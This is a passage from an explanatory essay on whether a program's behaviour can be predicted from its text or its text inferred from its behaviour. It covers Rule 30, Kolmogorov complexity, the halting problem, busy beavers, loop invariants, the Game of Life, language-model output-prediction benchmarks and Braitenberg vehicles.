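Each step takes the result of the previous step as its input. If we applied Rule 30 only once, we could read the result from its table, which lists the outcome for every combination of three cells. But after two steps a cell depends on five of the original cells, which have 32 combinations. After ten steps it depends on 21 cells, and a table of outcomes would need 2,097,152 entries. The program's text stays the same length however many steps we run. Repetition alone doesn't make a pattern surprising, though. If we change the rule to "a cell is black if it or either neighbour was black", one black cell grows into a solid black triangle, which most people could have predicted.

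Another reason is that the rule refers only to neighbouring cells, while the pattern spans the whole grid. Suppose a row in Rule 30 contains ten consecutive white cells with a black cell on either side. The white cells in the middle stay white, because 000 gives 0. The cell at the left end turns black, because 100 gives 1, and so does the cell at the right end, because 001 gives 1. The run therefore shrinks from ten cells to eight, then to six, and forms a white triangle that points downwards. There are no triangles in the table, but we can deduce them from these three entries. We can't easily deduce where the runs of white cells will appear. Wolfram reports that the first run of ten appears at step 67 and the first run of twenty at step 515.

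In an ordinary drawing program, a reader can point to the line that draws the roof of a house. No part of the ant's program refers to its highway, and both turning rules are at work all the way along it. This is also why a small edit can change the whole result. Rule 30 produces a disordered pattern from a single black cell. Changing its entry for 010 from 1 to 0 gives Rule 26, which produces a perfect Sierpinski triangle from the same start. Rule 26 draws the same triangle as Rule 90 because their tables differ only in the entry for 110, and Rule 90 never puts two black cells side by side when it starts from a single one. A reader comparing the tables for Rules 30 and 26 would see only one changed digit, with no sign of how much it changes the pattern.

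People also can't run many steps in their heads. Crichton and colleagues' participants could remember about seven values, and a row of Rule 30 already has seven cells at step 3. Working out 300 rows on paper takes 90,600 look-ups in the table, or about 25 hours at one per second. Following the ant to its highway takes less than three hours at that speed, but a single wrong turn can spoil everything after it. A computer does either job almost instantly.

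This last cause, unlike the others, depends on what people can picture. If they could picture a thousand rows of Rule 30 as easily as a falling ball, they would see the pattern as soon as they read the rule's table. The pattern still wouldn't be written in the table, but people would have little reason to remark on that.

### Measuring what the text leaves out

Rule 30's picture can count as simple or complicated, depending on whether we measure the program or the run. There is a standard measure for each.

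The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. The length depends on the programming language, but we can turn a program in one language into a program in another by adding an interpreter of fixed length, so the choice of language makes little difference for long outputs.

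A million zeros have very low complexity because the program "print 0 a million times" produces them. For a million coin flips, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the list of flips, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of n flips, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each program produces at most one list. So fewer than one list in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list.

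The first 1,000 rows of Rule 30, counting the starting row, contain exactly a million cells, excluding the white background. Their complexity is also very low, since a program for them needs only the eight-entry table, the starting cell and the number of rows. The centre column has a short program too, and Wolfram gives one of fewer than 100 characters that works for any number of cells. Rule 30's output is therefore similar to the million zeros in Kolmogorov complexity, although its centre column is similar to the coin flips in the statistical tests. Both results are correct, because the tests examine only the output, while the complexity depends on the shortest program for it, whether or not anyone knows that program.

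In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, defined *logical depth* to measure the work that goes into an output. It is roughly the time that the fastest of the near-shortest programs takes to produce the output, where "near-shortest" means within some fixed number of bits of the minimum length. Without this limit on length, every output would be shallow, because a program can contain a copy of the output and print it. The margin of a few bits keeps the measure from depending on a single shortest program that happens to be needlessly slow.

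An output is deep only if it has a short program but every such program takes a long time to run. A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because the shortest program is more or less a copy of the list, which is quick to print.

Rule 30's picture is less deep than it looks. Each of its million cells takes one look-up in the table, so the time to compute the picture is roughly proportional to the time to print it. The centre column may be deeper. Finding its first million cells by running the rule requires computing about a trillion cells and discarding nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether a short program could find them much faster. If none can, the column is considerably deeper than zeros or coin flips.

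| Output | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very low | Low |
| A million coin flips | About a million bits | Low |
| Rule 30, first 1,000 rows | Very low | Low for its size |
| Rule 30, first million cells of the centre column | Very low | Higher, if there is no shortcut |

### Is the surprise only in the observer?

Wolfram thinks examples like Rule 30 call for a new intuition. People expect complicated things to need complicated plans, and he attributes this to engineering, where we mostly build things whose behaviour we can foresee and so seldom meet simple rules that behave in complicated ways. In his notes, he acknowledges that programmers already know that it is often hard to foresee from the code what a program can do, and that programs can behave in seemingly random ways, "particularly when they are not working properly". Rule 30 behaves in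 a seemingly random way even when it is working properly, and Wolfram holds that such behaviour is common among simple programs.

One could object that "its text does not suggest its pattern" only means that the observer did not expect the pattern, which is a fact about the observer and not about the rule. Wolfram expected a simple pattern and was wrong, but a person who had already seen a hundred cellular automata might have expected a mess. A newcomer may be just as surprised by Rule 90, until somebody explains how the cells cancel.

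The objection is right about first impressions, and I think it holds completely for Rule 90. If that rule starts with two black cells separated by one white cell, we can tell without computing any rows that the white cell will stay white forever. The row is symmetrical around that cell and the rule treats left and right alike, so its two neighbours always have the same colour, and the XOR of two equal colours is white.

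Under Rule 30 the same start gives 11011 and then 1100101, and at step 3 the white cell turns black. The symmetry argument fails because the formula treats left and right differently. The cancelling argument fails because, when the centre cell is black, "centre OR right" is 1 whatever colour the right-hand cell has. That cell then does not affect the result, and two patterns that meet no longer combine in a simple way. Wolfram points out that without this effect the rule would be Rule 150, which makes a regular nested pattern and has a complete algebraic theory.

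Knowing how Rule 30 works doesn't make its pattern obvious. Wolfram had known the rule for more than 35 years when he offered a prize in 2019 for a proof that the centre column never starts to repeat. Erica Jen had shown in 1986 that no two columns can both become repetitive, but this leaves open whether a single one can. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026, preprint) proves that no column ever settles on one colour if the pattern starts with a finite, nonzero number of black cells. The proof depends on the OR in the rule. The same claim is false for Rule 90, where a row with only two black cells and one white cell between them produces a column that stays white under the middle cell. The paper leaves open whether a column in Rule 30 could end up alternating between two colours or repeating a longer sequence.

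These people know the eight entries by heart and have seen pictures with far more rows than anyone could draw, so inexperience can't explain why they are stuck. The objection still has some force, because someone may yet notice a fact about Rule 30 that makes its pattern as easy to follow as Rule 90's.

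## Can one tell what a program will do without running it?

The table for Rule 30 and the colours of its first row determine every later cell, but a person can know both without knowing the pattern. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing responds to a related claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He reports that machines surprise him very often, mostly because he works out what to expect in a hurry and gets it wrong. He blames the claim on a fallacy he thinks is common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that when a fact enters a mind, all its consequences enter at the same moment. He adds that people who assume this also tend to see no merit in merely working out consequences.

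Turing said his surprises came from careless work, so a more careful person might have avoided them. He also points out in the same paper that anyone with a machine's table and its present state can predict what it will do, and that a computer could make the prediction. But a computer that predicts this way goes through the other machine's steps one at a time, which amounts to running it. The harder question is whether some other calculation, which we can call a shortcut, gives the same result with much less work.

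### A shortcut for Rule 90

Rule 90 has one. Suppose it starts from a single black cell, and we number the positions from that cell, with negative numbers on the left. At step t, the cell at position x is black exactly when this number is odd:

C(t, (t + x)/2)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The cell is white if t + x is odd or x is more than t places from the start.

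The formula works because of Pascal's triangle, which lists the values of C(n, k) row by row. Each number is the sum of the two numbers diagonally above it. Rule 90 makes each cell the XOR of the two cells diagonally above it, and the XOR of two bits is 1 exactly when their sum is odd. So Rule 90 produces Pascal's triangle with every odd number replaced by 1 and every even number by 0.

At step 20, the cell at position −12 is black, because half of 20 − 12 is 4 and C(20, 4) is 4,845, which is odd. The cell at position 4 is white, because half of 20 + 4 is 12 and C(20, 12) is 125,970, which is even.

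We can tell whether C(n, k) is odd without calculating it. It is odd exactly when, in binary, n has a 1 in every place where k has a 1. In binary, 20 is 10100, 4 is 00100 and 12 is 01100. The only 1 in 4 is in the third place from the right, where 20 also has a 1, so C(20, 4) is odd. But 12 also has a 1 in the fourth place, where 20 has a 0, so C(20, 12) is even. At step one million, comparing 20 binary digits replaces filling in about a trillion cells.

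### Is there a shortcut for Rule 30?

Nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30. Wolfram explains that finding the nth cell of the centre column by running the rule takes a number of updates that grows like n². His 2019 prizes are for determining whether this column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white cells occur equally often in it in the long run, and whether the work of finding the nth cell has to grow at least as fast as n.

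Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its outcome with substantially less work than carrying out its steps. "Substantially" is somewhat imprecise, but his third question sets an exact threshold for one column of one rule.

Part of the case for irreducibility comes from another automaton, Rule 110. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can run any program on any input if given the right starting pattern. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that it can do so without an enormous loss of speed. A drastic shortcut for predicting Rule 110 from every starting pattern would therefore speed up every other program too, and few computer scientists think that is possible.

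Some runs of Rule 110 are still easy to predict. If all the cells start white, they stay white. No one has proved that Rule 30 is universal. *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize*, Wolfram Science's page about a 2007 competition, lists this as an unsolved problem. Wolfram conjectures that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated. If he is right, Rule 30 would be irreducible too.

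The prize questions also seem to be open. Condrey's proof about columns that settle on one colour doesn't answer the first. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, another preprint from September 2026, states that its results answer none of the three.

Even a proof that Rule 30's centre column never repeats wouldn't rule out a shortcut. Wolfram mentions another automaton whose centre column never repeats, although the colour of its nth cell depends only on whether n has an odd or even number of 1s in binary. A machine with two internal states could find the colour by reading the binary digits of n one by one. *Diagonal Periods* shows that a machine of this type for Rule 30, reading the digits from right to left, would need at least 8,191 states. This excludes the simplest shortcuts of that kind, but a larger machine or a different method could still exist.

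Wolfram also describes a shortcut that people had long searched for and wrongly assumed was impossible. Until the 1990s, they thought that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them in 1995, though the work still grows at least as fast as n.

### No program can check every program

The halting problem is to determine from a program's code whether it will eventually stop or run forever. According to Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025), Turing proved in 1936 that no universal procedure can do this.

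Suppose somebody has written a program halts(p, x) that always answers correctly whether program p stops on input x. A program is a text, so we can give it to another program as input, or even to itself. We could then write:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) gives "yes", repeat forever
    if halts(p, p) gives "no", stop
```

We can now run contrary on its own text. If halts gives "yes" for this case, contrary repeats forever, and if halts gives "no", contrary stops, so either answer is wrong. Therefore, no program can answer correctly in every case.

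In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly everything we might want to know about a program's results. Rice's theorem covers any property of the function a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

For example, suppose we had a tester that could always tell whether a program squares its input. Given any program p and input x, we could write a new program:

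```
combined(y):
    run p on x and ignore its result
    output y times y
```

If p stops on x, combined squares every number; otherwise, it never outputs anything. Applying the tester to the text of combined would therefore determine whether p stops on x, which we have just shown no program can do in general.

The same argument works for any property that a program with no output lacks, if we replace the squaring with a program that has the property. If a program with no output has the property, we can use the opposite property instead, since a test for one is also a test for the other. So no program can check every program against a specification like the one for square roots, or decide in every case whether two programs compute the same function.

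### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but neither shows that people can't understand some particular program. For a given program and input, one of two trivial programs, "output yes" and "output no", correctly answers whether the given program halts, and the difficulty is finding out which one.

The theorems also don't apply to questions about a limited number of steps. To find out whether a program halts within a million steps, we can run it for a million steps. Real computers have limited memory, so one without input or random numbers must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. We could therefore in principle settle every case by waiting, but the wait may be very long. Turing calculates that the computer then working at Manchester had about 10^50,000 possible states.

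Questions about a program's text are usually easy to answer. Another program can count its lines or check whether it contains the word "print". Sometimes we can also use the text to predict what will happen when the program runs. A program with no loops, backward jumps or parts that call themselves, even indirectly, must halt, because nothing in it can repeat forever.

A checker can also avoid the theorems by answering "don't know" in some cases. It can then be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and its makers can try to reduce the number of "don't know" answers.

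### The busy beaver

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that tests how far such checkers can get. Every Turing machine with n states that uses only the symbols 0 and 1 is started on a tape full of 0s. Some of them run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that halts. It is 1 for one state, 6 for two, 21 for three and 107 for four. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps.

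Here is the longest-running five-state machine that halts, as it appears in bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page from an online research collaboration:

```
1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_1RZ0LA
```

The five groups are the rules for states A to E. The first half of each group applies when the machine reads a 0, and the second half when it reads a 1. "1RB" means write 1, move right and go to state B, and Z means halt. Starting in state A, the machine writes four 1s in its first four steps and erases two of them in the next three. It halts after 47,176,870 steps.

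Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered this machine in 1989, but nobody could show that every other five-state machine either halted no later or never halted. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. The complete proof came in spring 2024, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, explain how it works. (A leading conference on the theory of computing accepted their paper for 2026, according to bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026).)

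The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Those that halt are easy to settle, because a computer can run them to the end. For the others, the collaborators wrote programs that try to prove that a machine never halts. Most of these programs search for a set of situations, each made up of a tape, a position and a state, that includes the starting one but no halting one. If no step leads out of the set, the machine runs forever.

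These programs failed on 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the whole argument.

The champion also turns out to have a shortcut. Pascal Michel showed in 1993 that its run repeatedly reaches a situation where the tape contains only an unbroken row of n 1s, and the machine is in state A on the 0 just to their left. What happens next depends on the remainder when we divide n by 3:

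| Remainder | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the same situation with (5n + 18)/3 1s |
| 1 | Reaches the same situation with (5n + 22)/3 1s |
| 2 | Halts |

The blank tape counts as n = 0. The number of 1s in the row is then 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and finally 12,284. Dividing 12,284 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine halts. We can work this out in fourteen short calculations instead of running all 47 million steps, though somebody first had to study the machine to find the formulas.

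With six states, formulas like these may still leave the question open. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge's list had 608 unsolved six-state machines, or 1,303 if we count equivalent machines separately. The best known, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails in coin tosses, it almost certainly never halts, but nobody has proved that they do.

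The Russian technology site iXBT described another example in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (October 2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge used a system based on the Gemini language model to find rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Each rule covers many steps at once, and the system proved the rules formally. It is still unknown whether the 11 machines halt.

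People can know that a machine halts even when no computer could finish running it. The six-state record holder takes more steps than 10 to the power 10 to the power 10 and so on, with over 11 million tens. People worked out that it halts by proving rules that let them skip vast stretches of the run.

Machines with more states can encode famous mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, and that two independent groups confirmed it. If the proof is right, the machine never halts.

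Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, the machine runs forever, but those axioms can't prove that it does. A given set of axioms can therefore fail to settle even whether one particular program halts.

### Proving what a loop does

The programs in the busy beaver proof look for a collection of situations that no step can leave. Programmers use the same idea to prove things about ordinary loops. This program takes two whole numbers, a and b, neither of them negative:

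```
r = 0
while b is above 0:
    if b is odd, add a to r
    double a
    halve b, dropping any remainder
output r
```

For 13 and 11, the run goes like this:

| r | a | b | r + a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 11 | 143 |
| 13 | 26 | 5 | 143 |
| 39 | 52 | 2 | 143 |
| 39 | 104 | 1 | 143 |
| 143 | 208 | 0 | 143 |

The last column never changes, and we can prove this for any inputs. If b is even, doubling a and halving b leaves a × b the same. If b is odd, dropping the remainder reduces a × b by the original a, which the loop has just added to r. An *invariant* is a condition that stays true through every round, such as "r + a × b equals the product of the two inputs". Each round also makes b smaller, so the loop must end with b at 0, when r equals the product of the inputs.

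The proof covers infinitely many runs without our having to carry out any of them. The argument that Euclid's subtractions preserve the common divisors also used an invariant. But somebody has to think of the invariant, and no automatic method can find a proof for every correct program.

The same approach can work for large programs, but it takes a lot of work. *seL4* (2009) describes how Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified an operating system's kernel, the part that controls access to the processor and memory. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and took around 20 person-years, including work on general tools. It shows that the C code always behaves as a formal specification requires. While proving this, the team found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had turned up in testing and early use.

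That proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of lower-level code work correctly. It also doesn't show that the specification describes what users want. Still, the team established what the kernel would do on more inputs than anyone could test. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the team was free to write code that was easier to prove correct.

### Predicting the larger pattern

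We often don't need to know every cell. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid that the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Here is a group of five live cells called a glider, over four steps:

```
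step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The last figure is the first one moved one cell down and one to the right. The glider makes this move every four steps, so after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal, as long as nothing gets in the way. The Game of Life is universal, like Rule 110, so no method can predict the fate of every pattern, but we can predict where a lone glider will be just by dividing the number of steps by four.

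In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description than listing every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. He uses gliders in the Game of Life as an example. People who watch the game soon stop thinking about single cells and start predicting what gliders will do. Their predictions are rough and sometimes fail, because a stray live cell can destroy a glider, but they save an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett also imagines a huge Life pattern that plays chess. We could predict a good deal about it by looking for strong chess moves, without computing any cells.

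Talking about gliders mostly saves time, since we can skip the steps in between. A shorter description can't be the whole advantage, because the rules of Life and the starting grid are already a very short description of everything that follows.

In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked systematically for such shortcuts. They grouped an automaton's cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and checked whether the coarse cells followed a simple rule of their own.

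Rule 146 is a good example to work by hand. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 means black. Divide the row into blocks of three, and call a block "full" if all three cells are black. After three steps, a block is full exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start.

To see why, suppose three cells side by side are black. The groups of three above them overlap, so if the first group is 100, the second must be 001. The third would then have to start with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 gives black. The first group can't be 001 either, because the second would then have to start with 01. So all three groups must be 111, which means there were five black cells in a row above them. By the same reasoning, there were seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier.

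A run of full blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps, whatever the other cells do. This prediction is exact but covers very little. If the row starts at random, only one block in eight is full at first, and soon hardly any are. We can then predict that a typical block won't be full, but not which of the seven other patterns it will contain.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried blocks of up to four cells and found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. These included Rule 110, so even a universal automaton can be predictable in some respects. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which they found no coarse rule.

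### Language models that predict a program's output

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can now read a program and state its output without running it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 cases, mostly from programming contests. Each program had one input that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run. For the longer run, the researchers also asked for the values of certain variables at a point inside a loop and again just after it.

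These are the percentages of correct answers among the responses they received:

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
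| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

In 2,397 comparisons of the same Python program under the same model setting, 528 answers went from right to wrong on the longer run and 147 went from wrong to right. Thirty of the 400 cases used the same routine for finding low-weight routes through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and no other setting answered any correctly.

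Length may not have caused all these errors, because the longer inputs also made the programs take different branches, handle larger numbers and produce longer outputs. For the Python programs, Chen and colleagues adjusted for the type of question and the model, and found no clear sign that the number of steps by itself made errors more likely.

Other tests had similar results, with exceptions. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as a run passed through more yes-or-no decisions, but Gemini 3 Pro's didn't. In *DuET* (2026), an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, coped with runs of up to about 100 steps. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) asked open models whether programs would finish or stop with an error. The models did best on short programs written by people and much worse on longer, more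 complicated ones. Their accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers changed the programming language's rules and gave them the new ones, which suggests that they relied partly on patterns from their training.

Reasoning complicates the idea that these models predict results without running anything. With reasoning turned on, a model can work through intermediate steps in text before it answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. Meta's model *CWM* (2025) goes further. Its training included records of Python runs, and it can write out a run line by line before giving the result, which is close to running the program on paper.

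A model may also find a shortcut. One of the contest programs that Chen and colleagues used has this loop, rewritten here in words:

```
zeros = 0, ones = 0, total = 0
for each digit of the input:
    if it is 0: zeros becomes 1, ones becomes the old zeros + the old ones
    if it is 1: zeros becomes the old ones, ones becomes the old zeros + 1
    add ones to total
output total
```

The longer input is 01 repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. After one, two, three and four pairs of digits, the total is 2, 6, 12 and 20, or 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. The pattern continues because after k pairs "zeros" is 2k − 2 and "ones" is 2, so the next pair adds 2k and then 2. The answer is therefore 501 × 502, or 251,502. A model that gives this answer may have worked through all 1,002 rounds or extrapolated from the first eight, and its benchmark score is the same either way.

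## Can one work back from behaviour to the program?

Busy beaver researchers knew every machine's rules and wanted to find out what the machines would do. Psychologists who study decisions start instead with records of what people choose, and they want to find rules that would produce those choices.

Turing gave a reason to think that inferring a program from its behaviour could be hopeless, even when the program is small. He set one up on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number.

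Turing's challenge was part of his answer to an argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. He agreed that nobody could write such rules of conduct. But he argued that people might still obey laws of behaviour, such as squeaking when pinched, and that a long search that found no such laws wouldn't show that there are none. The Manchester program obeyed laws, yet he doubted that an observer could discover them in a thousand years.

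Trying all 10^16 numbers with up to sixteen figures would take about 630 million years at two seconds each. In a thousand years, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies, or one for every 630,000 possible inputs. To predict the rest, the observer would have to guess the program, or at least find one that gives the same replies. The observer could fail because many programs fit the replies seen so far, or because finding even one that fits takes too much computation.

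### Many programs fit the same record

A sequence that begins 1, 2, 4 could come from doubling the last number, which makes the next number 8, or from adding 1, then 2, then 3, which makes it 7. Both rules are short, and both fit the first three numbers.

Seeing one more number in a sequence may not be enough to identify the rule behind it. The most pieces you can get from a pancake with zero, one, two and three straight cuts are 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the fourth number rules out doubling. A cake can also be cut horizontally, and the most pieces are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15. Someone who saw 1, 2, 4, 8 and concluded that the number doubles with each cut would be wrong about the cake at the next step.

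We can find a rule that makes any number come next. For example, if we count positions from 0, doubling gives 2ⁿ, and adding 992 × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 makes the sequence 1, 2, 4, 1000. The added term is 0 at positions 0, 1 and 2, and 992 at position 3. Most people would sensibly reject this rule as needlessly complicated, but we can't use simplicity to decide whether to expect 8 or 7.

Even a complete list of inputs and results is not enough to identify the process. The division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method, for example, give the same answer for every pair of numbers. LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts*, a textbook chapter by Michael Dawson, explains how timing and mistakes can help. If a calculator takes a little longer for 9 × 2 than for 9 × 1, and longer again by the same amount for 9 × 3, it may be adding 9 repeatedly. People who forget to carry a digit when they are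 overloaded are probably working column by column, whereas someone who pictured an abacus would make different mistakes. Timing would also distinguish the two versions of Euclid's method, because for 1,000 and 1, one needs a single division and the other needs 999 subtractions.

### A vehicle with two sensors

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles* describes an imaginary world where, as LibreTexts explains, scientists meet small moving machines and try to infer what is inside them from how they move. One of the simplest machines has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, and each wheel has its own motor. A wire runs from each sensor to one motor, and more light on the sensor makes that motor turn faster.

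Suppose the wires cross, so that the left sensor drives the right wheel, and a lamp is ahead and to the left. The left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings left towards the lamp. It speeds up as it gets closer, then runs into the lamp. If the wires don't cross, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings away to the right. Braitenberg called the crossed vehicle aggressive and the uncrossed one a coward, as an observer who knew nothing about the wiring might.

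If the wires stay uncrossed but light slows the motors down, the left wheel slows and the vehicle also turns left towards the lamp. An observer who recorded only the direction of each turn couldn't distinguish it from the aggressive vehicle, but one who also recorded speed could, because this vehicle slows down as it approaches.

Braitenberg called his general lesson the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention". It is fairly easy to invent a machine and see what it does, but hard to infer a machine from its behaviour. He thought that people who try to infer the machine usually imagine one more complicated than the real one. Few observers would guess, for example, that two wires are enough for aggression.

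### When searching costs too much

Sometimes the record of a program's behaviour is enough to identify it, and the only difficulty is the search. If each of Turing's 1,000 units held one binary digit, there would be 2^1000 ways to fill them, or about 10^301. If wrong programs reply more or less at random, each sixteen-figure reply excludes all but one in 10^16 of the remaining programs, so about twenty replies would exclude practically all the wrong ones. But an observer would have to test 10^301 programs to find the right one, unless there were a cleverer method.

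A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Here is a weak one:

```
x = seed
repeat: divide 5x + 3 by 16, replace x by the remainder, and output x
```

With 1 as the seed, the program outputs 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and 1, and then starts again. An observer who knows that it multiplies by some number a, adds some number b and takes the remainder after division by 16 can work out both numbers from the first three outputs. Since 11 follows 8 and 10 follows 11, 8a + b leaves a remainder of 11, and 11a + b leaves a remainder of 10. Subtracting the first from the second shows that 3a has the same remainder as 10 − 11, which is 15. The only possible a below 16 is 5. Since 5 × 8 leaves a remainder of 8, and the next output was 11, b must be 3.

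Cryptographers use much stronger generators, with seeds of 128 bits or more. An observer who knows such a generator's complete program but not its 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible seeds to consider. A thousand bits of output are enough to rule out practically all the wrong ones, but a computer testing a trillion seeds per second would take about 10^19 years to try them all. Cryptographers believe that no method is much faster for the best generators, though nobody has proved it.

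Turing noticed a related difficulty with machines that make some choices by throwing dice. He wrote that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has such a random element, because a machine whose choices depend on the digits of π behaves similarly.

### Looking for the shortest program

When many programs fit, we could choose the shortest. A shortest program always exists, and its length is the output's Kolmogorov complexity, but no program can find the shortest one for every output.

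The obvious way to find the shortest program that produces a given output is to try all programs in order of length until one prints the output and stops. But some programs never stop, and no general test can identify all of them. If a long program succeeds while a shorter one is still running, we may not know whether the shorter one will eventually succeed too.

No cleverer method can succeed in every case either. Suppose somebody had written shortest(t), which always finds the shortest program that prints the text t and stops. We could then write:

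```
go through all texts, shortest first
output the first text t for which shortest(t) is longer
    than a million characters, and stop
```

Such a text must exist, because there are infinitely many texts and only finitely many programs of up to a million characters. The program above prints it, and that program is probably only a few thousand characters long, including the code for shortest. (If shortest is very long, we can replace the million with a much larger number, which takes only a few extra characters to write.) The program therefore prints a text that no program of its length can print, which is impossible, so nobody can write shortest.

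People can still look for short programs and often find good ones. They can also set a limit on running time and test every program up to some length, but each extra binary digit doubles the number of programs. The shortest program needn't be the one that made the output. Someone working back from a picture made by the chaos game, for example, might well end up with Rule 90 instead.

### Rules learned from a picture

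Inventing a machine is easy only if the inventor accepts whatever it does. An inventor who wants a particular result has to search for a rule that produces it. There are only 256 possible rules for the simplest cellular automata, but *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) points out that the number grows exponentially for larger ones. If each cell on a square grid is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, there are 2^512 possible rules, or about 10^154.

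In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and three colleagues describe a way to search for rules without trying them one by one. They replaced the rule's table with a small neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, to make a *neural cellular automaton*. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its visible colour, one indicates whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning. All cells use the same network, which has about 8,000 weights. At each step, the network takes a cell's numbers and the differences between its neighbours, and computes a change to the cell's numbers. Only a random half of the cells change at each step.

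To find the weights, the researchers start with a single live cell, run the automaton for a random number of steps and compare the picture with a target, such as a lizard emoji. Because the numbers vary smoothly, a standard algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the mismatch and adjust all the weights to reduce it. After many rounds, the single cell grows into a lizard. This is Simon's task of finding the recipe for a given blueprint. *Neural Cellular Automata Manifold* (2020) describes the aim similarly, as creating a complex program that can generate the picture.

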